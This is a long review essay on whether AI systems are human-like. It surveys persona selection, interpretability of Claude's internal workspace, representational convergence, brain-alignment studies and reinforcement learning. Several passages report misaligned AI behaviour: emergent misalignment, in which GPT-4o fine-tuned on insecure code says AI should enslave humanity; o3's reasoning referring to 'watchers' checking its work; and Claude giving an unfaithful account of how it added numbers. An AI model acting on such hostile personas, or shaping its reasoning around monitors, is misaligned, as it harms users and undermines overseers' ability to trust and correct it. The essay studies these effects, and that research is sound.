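Persona selection and the simulator view overlap, so the same result often supports both. Training can produce agents with no human character at all, which is one solid fact in favor of the shoggoth view. Networks that started from random weights and never saw a human game have learned to play chess and Go better than any person. Marks and colleagues still expect post-training to reuse the characters a language model already has, because this is an easy way to fit the training data. They compare it to evolution, which adapted one set of forelimb bones to many uses instead of growing a new limb for each. It is unclear how much models learn from scratch in post-training. In 2025, Guo and colleagues found that models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining data,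 while Donoway and colleagues found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities.

### Animals and ghosts

Karpathy compares animal minds and language models by what shaped them. Evolution gave animals fear, anger and disgust as built-in rules for survival, and social animals use much of their brains to tell friends from enemies. A language model gets most of its training signal from imitating human text, which he says makes it a "shape shifter" that can adopt the manner of any part of its data. Reinforcement learning then trains it to guess what task it has been set and how to collect the reward. Companies also test versions of a model on large numbers of users and keep the ones people return to, which favors behavior that wins approval. He sums this up as less biological evolution and more commercial evolution.

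Andrej Karpathy called language models "ghosts" in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), a response to an interview with the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He explained why on a podcast soon afterwards, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that engineers train models to imitate people and what people have put on the internet, rather than running anything like evolution, and that the product is entirely digital and mimics humans. Karpathy thinks developers could make the models somewhat more like animals over time, and that they should. But he also suggested that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds (quoted in Hua, *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*).

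This argument is about causes, and it mainly concerns models' motives and workings. It gives a good reason not to expect a model to fear death just because every animal does. But models learn from text written by humans, who are animals, and a network that imitates frightened people can learn to behave as if frightened without ever having met a predator. Marks and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Neither reward nor user approval obviously favours such behaviour, while persona selection explains it easily. It doesn't follow that Gemini felt panic. Karpathy accepts that the distinction between models and animals is muddled, because training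 on human work still roots the models in animal intelligence.

### Emergent misalignment

If training on one act changes a model's whole character, teaching it to do one bad thing should make it worse in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) found this in *Emergent Misalignment*, though they had not set out to test the persona account. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exercises in which it gave users insecure code without warning them. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight such questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humanity, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

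In a control experiment, the researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. This copy did not become hostile, so the hostility came from what writing the code implied about the writer, rather than from the code itself.

Some invented numbers can illustrate how the persona account explains this. Suppose a network assigns a 1% probability to its assistant being malicious and 99% to it being helpful. A malicious assistant slips a flaw into the code half the time, and a helpful one does so by accident 1% of the time, so the malicious assistant is 50 times as likely to give a flawed answer. After one flawed example, the odds of malice rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about a third. After two, they are 2,500:99, or about 96%. If the user has asked for a flaw, both assistants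 will supply it, so the odds don't change. About 80% of answers were not misaligned, which suggests that real training is messier. Marks and colleagues note that flawed code also fits a careless or sarcastic assistant.

Developers now use the same effect as a remedy, called inoculation prompting. They rewrite the training requests to ask openly for the bad behaviour, so that producing it no longer suggests that the assistant has a bad character. Marks and colleagues compare this with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. Training on harmless material can also have broader effects. A model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

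Wang and colleagues (2025) later looked inside the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. In versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned, one feature was more active than before, and it also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Turning this feature up made the model behave worse, and turning it down made it behave better. Training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. This suggests that the harmful training had strengthened a villainous character the network had already learned, instead of creating a new set of aims.

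This evidence is about motives, and it favours persona selection and the simulator view. A shoggoth could have learned to write bad code without changing in any other way. The traits also occur together, as they do in human writing. But the change is faster than we would expect in a person. A programmer who did several thousand exercises in writing insecure code might pick up bad habits, but would hardly come to favour enslaving humanity, and would not recover after a few hundred exercises in writing good code. The model that switches between characters may therefore not be human-like, even if each character is recognisably human.

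### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A language model can do a task in a way people don't and still describe its method as a person would. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They broke its activity into features and traced how those features influenced one another as the model produced an answer.

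When Claude added 36 and 59, the researchers found two parallel paths. One estimated the total, putting it somewhere in the low nineties. The other used only the last digits and determined, as if from a table, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

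The researchers suggest that the model learned these two things separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but nobody had written down how to do sums inside a network, so it had to develop its own method during training. The persona account fits well here, since the assistant gives the explanation we would expect from a helpful person, whatever the network did. The study is weaker evidence against a shoggoth. We would expect a hidden agent to give a false report, but nothing in the trace suggested an intention to mislead.

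People, like machines, can do something one way and describe it another. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, point out that people often invent explanations of their own mental processes. For example, in experiments on "choice blindness", people give reasons for a choice they did not make. Remembering that 6 and 9 make 15 while estimating the rough size of a total is also not very strange. The addition study therefore shows unfamiliar workings but a fairly familiar failure of self-knowledge, and it provides little evidence about motives.

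### A workspace inside the network

People can describe only a small part of what their brains are doing. You can say what you plan to cook tonight, but not how you are keeping your balance. Global workspace theory explains this by comparing the brain to a set of specialists that mostly work alone. Now and then, a piece of information enters a workspace they all share, and the person can then talk about it and reason with it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar workspace in Claude.

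A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the layer updates. The researchers wanted to know which words an activation in the middle of the stack would dispose the model to say, now or later. They used two formulas:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

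word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

- h is the activation at the layer under study, and h_final is the activation at the last layer.
- ∂h_final / ∂h measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second, both at the same token and at later ones.
- J is the average of this effect over many positions in a thousand texts. Averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one text and keeps the general tendency.
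- W is the model's own table for turning its final activation into a score for every token it knows. "Norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" converts the scores into probabilities.

The result is a ranked list of words for each token and layer. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens. It picks out a part of the activity that they call the J-space. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, but it does much more than prepare words for output.

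Given the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the phrase nor the answer, but it was near the top of the list in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. On 50 questions that needed an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.5 also worked through (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in the order a person would, with 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the list in successively later layers. So even if each addition works as it does in Haiku, the model can do the steps in a familiar order.

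Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the researchers deleted the ten most active word directions at each token across a range of layers. The heaviest version reduced success on two-step questions almost to zero, but the model still judged the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because the text then served as the workspace.

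This similarity is in how the network works, and it is unexpected because nobody designed the network to have a workspace. It doesn't favour any of the rival accounts, because the workspace already exists after pretraining, before developers create the assistant. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that repeats a small example on an open model, adds that the finding doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

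Dehaene and Naccache developed the brain theory on which the study draws, and Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the company invited their response. They call the finding a landmark. They have some stake in seeing their theory confirmed, but they also list differences that matter:

- People can hold about three or four things in mind at once. The J-space holds about 25 words at a time, although many of these overlap, and a later analysis put the number of separate ideas at around six.
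- The theory predicts that the brain's workspace depends on specialised cells with long connections. The J-space is spread over the same units that do everything else.
- Activity in the brain goes round in loops and continues when a person is resting. In a language model it passes once through the layers for each token, although the model does feed its own output back in.
- Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its own past.

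Another sign of a human workspace is that information enters it all at once or not at all. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 ordinary sentences containing a blend of two country names and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the model's activity changed smoothly with the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the layers, it jumped to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for such an experiment. They think the results point to a system of limited capacity, but that it is still unclear whether its limits resemble ours.

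The study is less informative about concepts than it might seem, because the lens can only find ideas that have a one-token name, so everything it finds will look like a human word. Most of the network's activity lies outside the J-space and could include distinctions that have no human name, as Pierucci and colleagues suggest. The list was sometimes unintelligible, and the researchers do not know whether this was noise or something they failed to recognise.

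### Predicting what people choose

If language models absorb human psychology from text, they should be good at predicting what people will do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a model built to make such predictions. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments with more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. The experiments included choosing between slot machines with unknown odds, memorising lists and sorting objects into categories.

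Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data more accurately than the original Llama did, and in nearly every experiment it beat the specialised models psychologists had built for the task. It still did well when the researchers changed the cover story of an experiment or added a third option to a choice between two. Its internal activity also predicted brain scans of people doing similar tasks better than Llama's did, though its training data included no scans.

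Critics doubt that this makes Centaur a model of the human mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could repeat as many as 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people can usually repeat about seven. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed or altered the instructions in several tasks, and Centaur still sometimes predicted the participants' choices better than the psychologists' models did. It may therefore rely partly on patterns in the answers, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice, which it could use without understanding the task as the participants did.

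*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Centaur's behaviour differed systematically from people's when it took part in experiments by itself, making its own choices and continuing from their results. Psychologists usually test a model by giving it the choices a person has made so far and asking for the next one, so each prediction is based on what a real person did.

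The critics have the stronger argument about how Centaur works. A model that can repeat 256 digits does not share our memory, however well it predicts our bets. Centaur's success is better evidence about what a network can represent. It shows that human text and human choices contain enough information to predict people's behavior in a wide range of situations. It is almost no evidence about motives, since a bookmaker can predict what gamblers will do without wanting to gamble. The result fits persona selection and the simulator view, which both require a network that can model many different people, but it doesn't rule out a shoggoth, which would find the same skill useful.

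### Is anything behind the assistant?

The accounts disagree most clearly about what the network does when it is not writing the assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model treated the request as text inside a programming file and continued the file instead of writing a poem. If an agent with its own purposes were always directing the output, we might expect some sign of those purposes here, but there was none.

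Another test gave evidence against the strict simulator view. Researchers wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to give Claude Sonnet 4.5. The task for heads was to work out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and the task for tails was to write a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it as the user. A pure predictor would have no basis for treating either result as more likely, but Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, it consistently leaned towards the task that the assistant prefers, while the same network before post-training was usually close to even.

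Some of the assistant's preferences had evidently spread beyond its own lines. On the shoggoth view, the network could have acquired preferences of its own. On the simulator view, the assistant's traits could have spread to the other characters. The second explanation is simpler, because the preferences are the same ones the assistant expresses openly, and a shoggoth with alien aims would have no particular reason to share its preference for dice over poison.

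Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used the Jacobian lens to compare Sonnet 4.5 with its pretrained version. Both models read a message from a user who said Tylenol had relieved their pain. When the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, words such as "unsafe" and "WARNING" appeared in the post-trained model's workspace while it was still reading. In the pretrained version, the words at that point were about pain. Post-training seems to have given the assistant's point of view a privileged place in the network, so the assistant is no longer just one character among many. This is hard to reconcile with a strict simulator view but compatible with persona selection.

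In one experiment, the workspace contained an objection that the model usually did not voice. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then made it begin its reply with the option it liked less. The word "BUT" became prominent in the workspace, far more than in the pretrained version, but the model still argued for that option in 88% of cases. When the researchers made it begin with a factual mistake or an obviously wrong opinion, it went on to defend the claim only 3% of the time.

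The model's ability to hold back an objection so completely is relevant to worries about a shoggoth, but the objection was the assistant's own. When the researchers told the model to play a demon, a poet or some other character, the words "fictional" and "disclaimer" also appeared just before it began its reply. If there was someone behind these characters, it was the assistant, which fits the actor view.

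Deleting part of the workspace also made Claude's language flat and mechanical when it described its own stream of consciousness or a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. This fits the persona account, since the network apparently uses the same resources to describe the assistant's inner life as anyone else's. Similarly, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in several models' activity that separates the assistant from other characters. This direction already exists after pretraining, when it seems to represent helpful, professional kinds of people.

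None of these tests can rule out a shoggoth that has not yet had a reason to act. Researchers search most easily for features they can recognise, and Marks and colleagues warn that this may make the network look more human than it is. Post-trained models also contain some features that their pretrained versions lack, although these made up less than 1% of the total in one comparison. There is therefore better evidence that the assistant has recognisably human-like motives than that nothing else in the network has any. Those motives may not be stable either, since 6,000 coding exercises were enough to change them. Marks and colleagues think that much more post-training would give the network more opportunity to learn aims that did not come from any character. They are unsure whether this will make their account less reliable, but they did not notice it becoming less reliable in 2025, when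 post-training grew substantially.

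## Do AI systems become less human-like as they grow more capable?

If heavier training can weaken an assistant's human character, today's models may be a poor guide to a superintelligence, so it matters whether systems become more or less like us as they improve. Researchers have measured this best for concepts, meaning how a network groups and relates the things it has learned about, and for the internal processes behind vision and reading. They know much less about motives, which may not follow the same trend as concepts.

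### A shared picture of the world

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they represent the world in more similar ways, even if one learned from photographs and another from text. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same animal, and a network that predicts either one well enough will end up modelling the animal. Huh and colleagues also argued that few representations work well for many tasks at once, so a network that has to do more tasks has fewer to choose from.

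Greater competence may narrow the range of possible minds. A superintelligence might then share many of our concepts just because it had learned about the same world.

Nobody can compare two networks number by number, because the third number in one network's activations has nothing to do with the third number in another's. Researchers compare relationships instead. They might show 1,024 photographs to a vision model, give the captions to a language model, and check which items each network places close together. One measure, called mutual k-nearest neighbours, is:

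score = average over all items of (shared neighbours ÷ k)

Here, k is the number of neighbours to check, usually 10. Suppose we take the ten photographs nearest to a picture of a beagle in the vision model, and the ten captions nearest to the beagle's caption in the language model. If four of those captions describe photographs in the first list, the beagle scores 0.4. The score expected by chance is about 0.01.

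A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses every pair of items, not just near neighbours. For each network, researchers make a table of how similar its activations are for the two items in each pair, then calculate how well the two networks' tables agree.

### The re-test

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large networks can look alike by accident. Larger networks usually have longer lists of activations, and when only about a thousand items are compared, long lists give a high CKA similarity score even if the networks have nothing in common. Larger networks also tend to have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 chances of a high score by luck, while two 40-layer networks have 1,600.

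To correct for both effects, Gröger and his co-authors shuffled the items so that the photographs no longer matched their captions. They repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers, and took the score that only 5% of the shuffles beat as the new zero:

corrected score = (raw score − shuffled score) ÷ (1 − shuffled score)

A negative result counts as zero. In an invented example, two large networks have a raw score of 0.40, but shuffling alone can produce 0.30, so their corrected score is 0.14. Two small networks with a raw score of 0.30 and a shuffled score of 0.10 have a corrected score of 0.22, so they are more alike despite their lower raw score.

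Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that capable networks come to agree on which things are close to which, but not on the overall layout, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A correlation of 0.45 still gives some support for a single shared picture, but much weaker support than Huh and colleagues seemed to have.

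*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the correction but disputes the conclusion. Unlike CKA, the neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers designed a global test that also ignores exact distances. They connected all the items in each network's activations with the shortest possible set of links, like planning the shortest road system that connects every town in a country, and counted how many links two networks had in common. After correction, this overlap also grew with the models' ability, so the agreement is not only local.

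The trend weakened when they required the shared roads to have similar lengths as well. Each shared road then counted for:

weight = exp(−|log(length in A) − log(length in B)| ÷ τ)

A and B are the two networks, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If a distance is 10% longer in one network than in the other, it counts for 0.91 when τ is 1, but for less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01. The stricter settings therefore reject differences that would hardly matter on most maps. You et al. have good evidence that networks don't converge on exact distances, but networks could still be converging on rough ones.

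### Do the shared features match ours?

Pierucci and colleagues point out that two networks might independently learn the same distinction even if no human concept matches it. Networks could therefore become more alike without becoming more human-like, so to measure how human-like they are, we need to compare them with people, or at least with other primates.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares 162 vision models. The researchers recorded each model's activations for 22,248 photographs of objects and reduced these activations to 50 "dimensions" per model. A dimension is a pattern that is strong in some pictures and weak in others. One might pick out animals and another red things. The researchers then measured how consistently each dimension appeared in the other models.

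For each dimension, the researchers showed volunteers the 64 pictures in which it was strongest and asked what the pictures had in common. Volunteers found no pattern for 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared ones. The most shared dimensions mostly grouped pictures by the kind of object. Models with more shared dimensions were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys, a part of the brain that helps to recognise objects (correlation 0.74). These models were better at predicting people too. In one test, people chose the odd one out of three pictures. Models predicted the choice 42% of the time using the more widely shared half of their dimensions and 37% of the time using the other half, compared with 33% for guessing.

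This suggests that vision models share with humans some of what they share with each other. But Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation between how widely a model's dimensions were shared and either its size (0.08) or its accuracy (−0.04), so the likeness doesn't grow with ability. The study may overstate how much unrelated minds would share, because the models were all built for tasks that people find useful and the pictures showed everyday objects.

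The less shared dimensions accounted for just as much of how each model organised the pictures. They are an obvious place to look for the concepts without human counterparts that Pierucci and colleagues discuss, though some may be ordinary patterns that volunteers failed to spot in 64 photographs.

### Better vision, worse models of the brain

For several years after 2012, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the activity of monkey neurons more accurately. Many neuroscientists hoped that engineers would explain vision as a by-product of improving AI.

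The trend has since reversed, according to Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*. They tested 135 networks against recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys. For each network, they fitted a formula that predicted each neuron's response from the network's activations, then tested the formula on a picture left out of the fitting. They compared the results with the networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A small network with 74.3% accuracy predicted the neurons' responses as well as a much larger one with 84.9% accuracy. Among the best networks, higher accuracy went with worse predictions of the neurons' responses.

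The recordings help explain why, because they show which parts of a picture made the neurons respond. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects, and things that usually appear near faces, while the units of the most accurate networks responded strongly to the background. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can score well by relying on the background, but monkeys do not recognise cows that way.

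Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found the same reversal in larger collections of models. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of how well models predict brain data, models matched monkey neurons better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, but worse beyond that. At the peak, they explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. In another collection, 111 models were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of the four, released in 2023, predicted the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

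The researchers also asked people to mark the parts of each picture that helped them recognise the object. The best-matching model captured about half of the variation in these markings. Models that recognised objects more accurately matched the markings much less closely, and relied more on background textures and even watermarks.

This divergence can be reversed. In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues trained six networks with an extra penalty for relying on parts of a picture that people had not marked. These networks predicted the monkeys' neurons better than any of the others, without losing accuracy. Their designs were ordinary, so the main problem was probably the training. A vision model can become more accurate without becoming less human-like, but it may become less human-like unless someone trains it not to.

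In the 2023 study, each monkey saw only 14 pictures, and the electrodes were in areas that respond especially to faces, which weakens the result. The larger comparisons in 2025 make it less likely that the trend appeared only because of those pictures.

### Evidence that points the other way

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 models themselves, so that they could vary size and data separately. They summarised the results in two curves, where C is the amount of computing used in training (in units of 10¹³ calculations) and a perfect match scores 1:

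match with neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

match with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

The match with neurons levels off at 0.48 as computing increases, but it does not fall. The match with behaviour, which depends on whether a model confuses the same objects as primates do, keeps improving, though on this curve halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computing. If the curves hold, a vision model's mistakes can keep becoming more like a primate's after its inner activity has stopped doing so.

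In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabeled images, and found that larger versions matched human brain scans better. The average correlation with the scans rose from 0.096 for a model with 21 million weights to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion, a small gain for a fifty-fold increase in size. The gain came mostly in brain areas far from the first stages of vision, including part of the frontal lobe. The best matches came from the largest models trained on the most photographs of the kind people take, such as street scenes, rather than on satellite images or pictures of cells.

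Researchers can also miss a trend by looking at the wrong layer of a network. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment*, a 2026 study, used vision models to work out from brain activity which picture a person was viewing. Larger models seemed no better for this when the study used each model's final layer, but they did consistently better when it used the best intermediate layer. This can't explain Linsley's results, because his team already used the best layer of every network.

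The usual measure, how well a model predicts brain activity, may also be too easy to score well on. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared a wide range of vision models with scans of people's visual cortex. The best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did, though they are presumably not more human-like than another person. A large network has so many activations that a fitted formula can usually find some combination that matches the scans. High scores are therefore weak evidence that a model sees as we do, and small differences between good models' scores mean little.

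These studies compared different species, kinds of recording and training methods, so they don't directly contradict one another. Together, they suggest that early gains in ability made vision models more like primates, but that later gains did not reliably do so. Training data and methods seem to affect this likeness more than ability does.

### Readers who are hard to surprise

Language models show a similar pattern. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews research on the brain's language areas. In one study, the strongest models predicted nearly 100% of the variation in brain responses that wasn't noise. But another study tracked models as they trained on 300 billion tokens, and their match with the brain peaked after 2 to 8 billion, then levelled off or declined. This match rose with the models' grasp of grammar and word patterns, rather than with their ability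 to use language to get things done.

Reading speed gives a clearer example. People slow down at words they do not expect, and researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word)

A word's surprisal rises as its probability falls, from 2 bits at one in four to 10 bits at one in 1,024. For some years, language models that predicted words better also explained reading times better. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that this relationship has reversed because models now predict words far better than people can. A reader may pause over an obscure surname in an article, but a model that has seen the name thousands of times gives it a high probability, and the resulting low surprisal wrongly suggests that the reader won't pause.

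Oh and Linzen attribute the decline to the amount of text the models train on and to their better memory for both that text and the earlier part of the passage. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) describes the same decline in larger models and in models trained on more data. As models improve, researchers gain more from adding simple counts of how common each word or pair of words is, which suggests that the models' predictions are drifting away from what readers expect. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the same reversal in brain scans.

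This is a difference in ability and memory, and we can infer little about motives from it. A person who had read most of the internet would also be hard to surprise. But the difference shows that a system trained only to imitate human text can become less like any individual reader, because it learns from millions of writers at once.

### Learning from experience instead of imitation

Reinforcement learning can make a system less human-like than imitation does. The best-known examples are game-playing programs from the AI company DeepMind. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from records of human games. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. AlphaZero then applied the same approach to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

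In 2017, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind compared AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go, with a similar network trained on human games. The network trained on human games better predicted professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day. It rediscovered many standard human sequences, but was late to learn "ladders", a long pattern of captures that beginners usually learn in their first lessons. So AlphaGo Zero acquired the most useful human knowledge of Go without human examples, but in a different order, and it also played in ways that humans did not.

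Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can play itself millions of times. A language model handles much messier tasks and starts from human text, but reinforcement learning can still greatly change how it solves problems. Suppose a model uses a familiar method for a type of problem 99% of the time and an unusual one 1% of the time. The familiar method works in 60% of attempts, and the unusual one in 90%. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each method by its success rate, the odds of the model using the unusual method grow by half every round. They rise from 1 to 99 at the start to about 34 to 1 after 20 rounds, when the model uses the unusual method 97% of the time.

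Training in this example favoured the odd method because it worked better, not because it was odd. If the familiar method had worked better, the same training would have removed the odd one and made the model more consistently human-like. Training also cannot strengthen a method that the model never tries, and developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. Reinforcement learning will therefore make a model less human-like mainly where people's methods are not the best available and the model has some chance of finding better ones.

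Silver and Sutton want AI to depend less on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that useful human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that it can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. They propose agents that learn over months or years from the effects of their own actions. For example, a health assistant might be rewarded based on measurements of a user's sleep and heart rate instead of an expert's opinion of its advice. One of their examples of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about 100,000 proofs based on human work and then generated 100 million more.

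In "Welcome to the Era of Experience," David Silver and Richard Sutton expect AI agents that learn from their own experience to stop reasoning as humans do. They suggest that an AI trained to imitate human thought five thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. It would have needed to test its ideas against the world to find a better explanation.

Silver and Sutton's programme is more likely to make an agent's methods unlike ours than its concepts. An agent that experiments with falling objects will probably arrive at something like gravity, as Huh and colleagues would predict. But its motives would depend on the reward. They suggest that users could adjust the reward when they are unhappy with the results. This keeps people in charge of what the agent pursues, but it does not give the agent a person's reasons for pursuing it.

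### Strange words in the reasoning

Models' chains of thought may already show signs of this drift. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied OpenAI's reasoning models. The written reasoning of one model, o3, was often hard to follow. It repeatedly used common words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" where no ordinary writer would put them. It also mentioned "watchers", apparently meaning whoever might be checking its work.

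One explanation is that the words are shorthand. Training that rewards only the final answer doesn't push a model to write for a reader, and a doctor's private notes can be just as baffling. Another is that the words serve no purpose. If "overshadow" appeared by chance in many successful attempts, training would have reinforced it along with the useful steps. The most interesting possibility is that some of the words stand for distinctions that English lacks.

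DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported a related result for its R1 models in 2025. An early version mixed languages in its reasoning. When the developers added a reward for sticking to one language, the model did slightly worse at its tasks. The mixing therefore probably helped a little, but bilingual people also mix languages, so it isn't in itself a sign of alien thought.

We could learn more by replacing a strange word with a plain one partway through a model's reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. If it never does, the word was a label or a habit. Even if it does, the word may have an ordinary meaning that we haven't worked out. Strange wording is therefore weak evidence that a model thinks in a strange way. Plain wording isn't much more reliable as evidence of ordinary thought. For example, Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method when it had used a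 different one.

Pachocki gives other reasons why written reasoning is becoming harder to rely on. Models now mix it with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free from training pressure. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

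### An uneven set of abilities

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is much better at research mathematics than at some puzzles for ordinary people. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem in the set that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of the games, but Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up that every company's models use, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

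We would expect a person who could do nearly all of the mathematics to manage the games too. But this gap is closing quickly. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5% in March 2026 and about 30% in July. On the day Astra reached 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% with a set-up that included OpenAI's own tools for managing what information the model has available during a long session. That figure isn't comparable with other companies' scores on the standard set-up, but it suggests that much of Astra's remaining difficulty was in keeping track of a long game rather than in understanding it.

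AI systems' research work is uneven in a similar way. According to OpenAI, high-level planning makes up only a minimal share of the research that its staff hand over to agents, although experiments per researcher had reached a record in August (Fortune, 2026). Pachocki says that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem at once, but it may take years to find out whether a research plan was wise. If he is right, the uneven profile of abilities reflects what developers can measure, and we should expect new gaps wherever good work is hard to score.

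### Pachocki's argument

Pachocki argues from how AI develops to how it may behave, starting with the claim that machine intelligence is "not directly comparable" to human intelligence. Systems surpass people on some tasks while lagging on others, so no single scale can measure their progress, and each advance makes it harder to tell exactly how capable they are. Astra's scores support this. We can still compare a system with people on one task at a time, as ARC Prize does, but we can't use the result to predict how it will do on the next, as we could with a person. Pierucci and colleagues observe that "alien" here refers mainly to a system's origin and its mix of abilities. We can't infer a system's goals from Pachocki's starting claim alone.

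Pachocki then argues that because machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process, we cannot assume that it follows human principles or extends them to new situations as a person would. He thinks this matters most for what he calls value alignment, which means having principles that hold when instructions are unclear or nobody is watching. A system could lack such principles and still pursue the goal it has been given, which he calls goal alignment.

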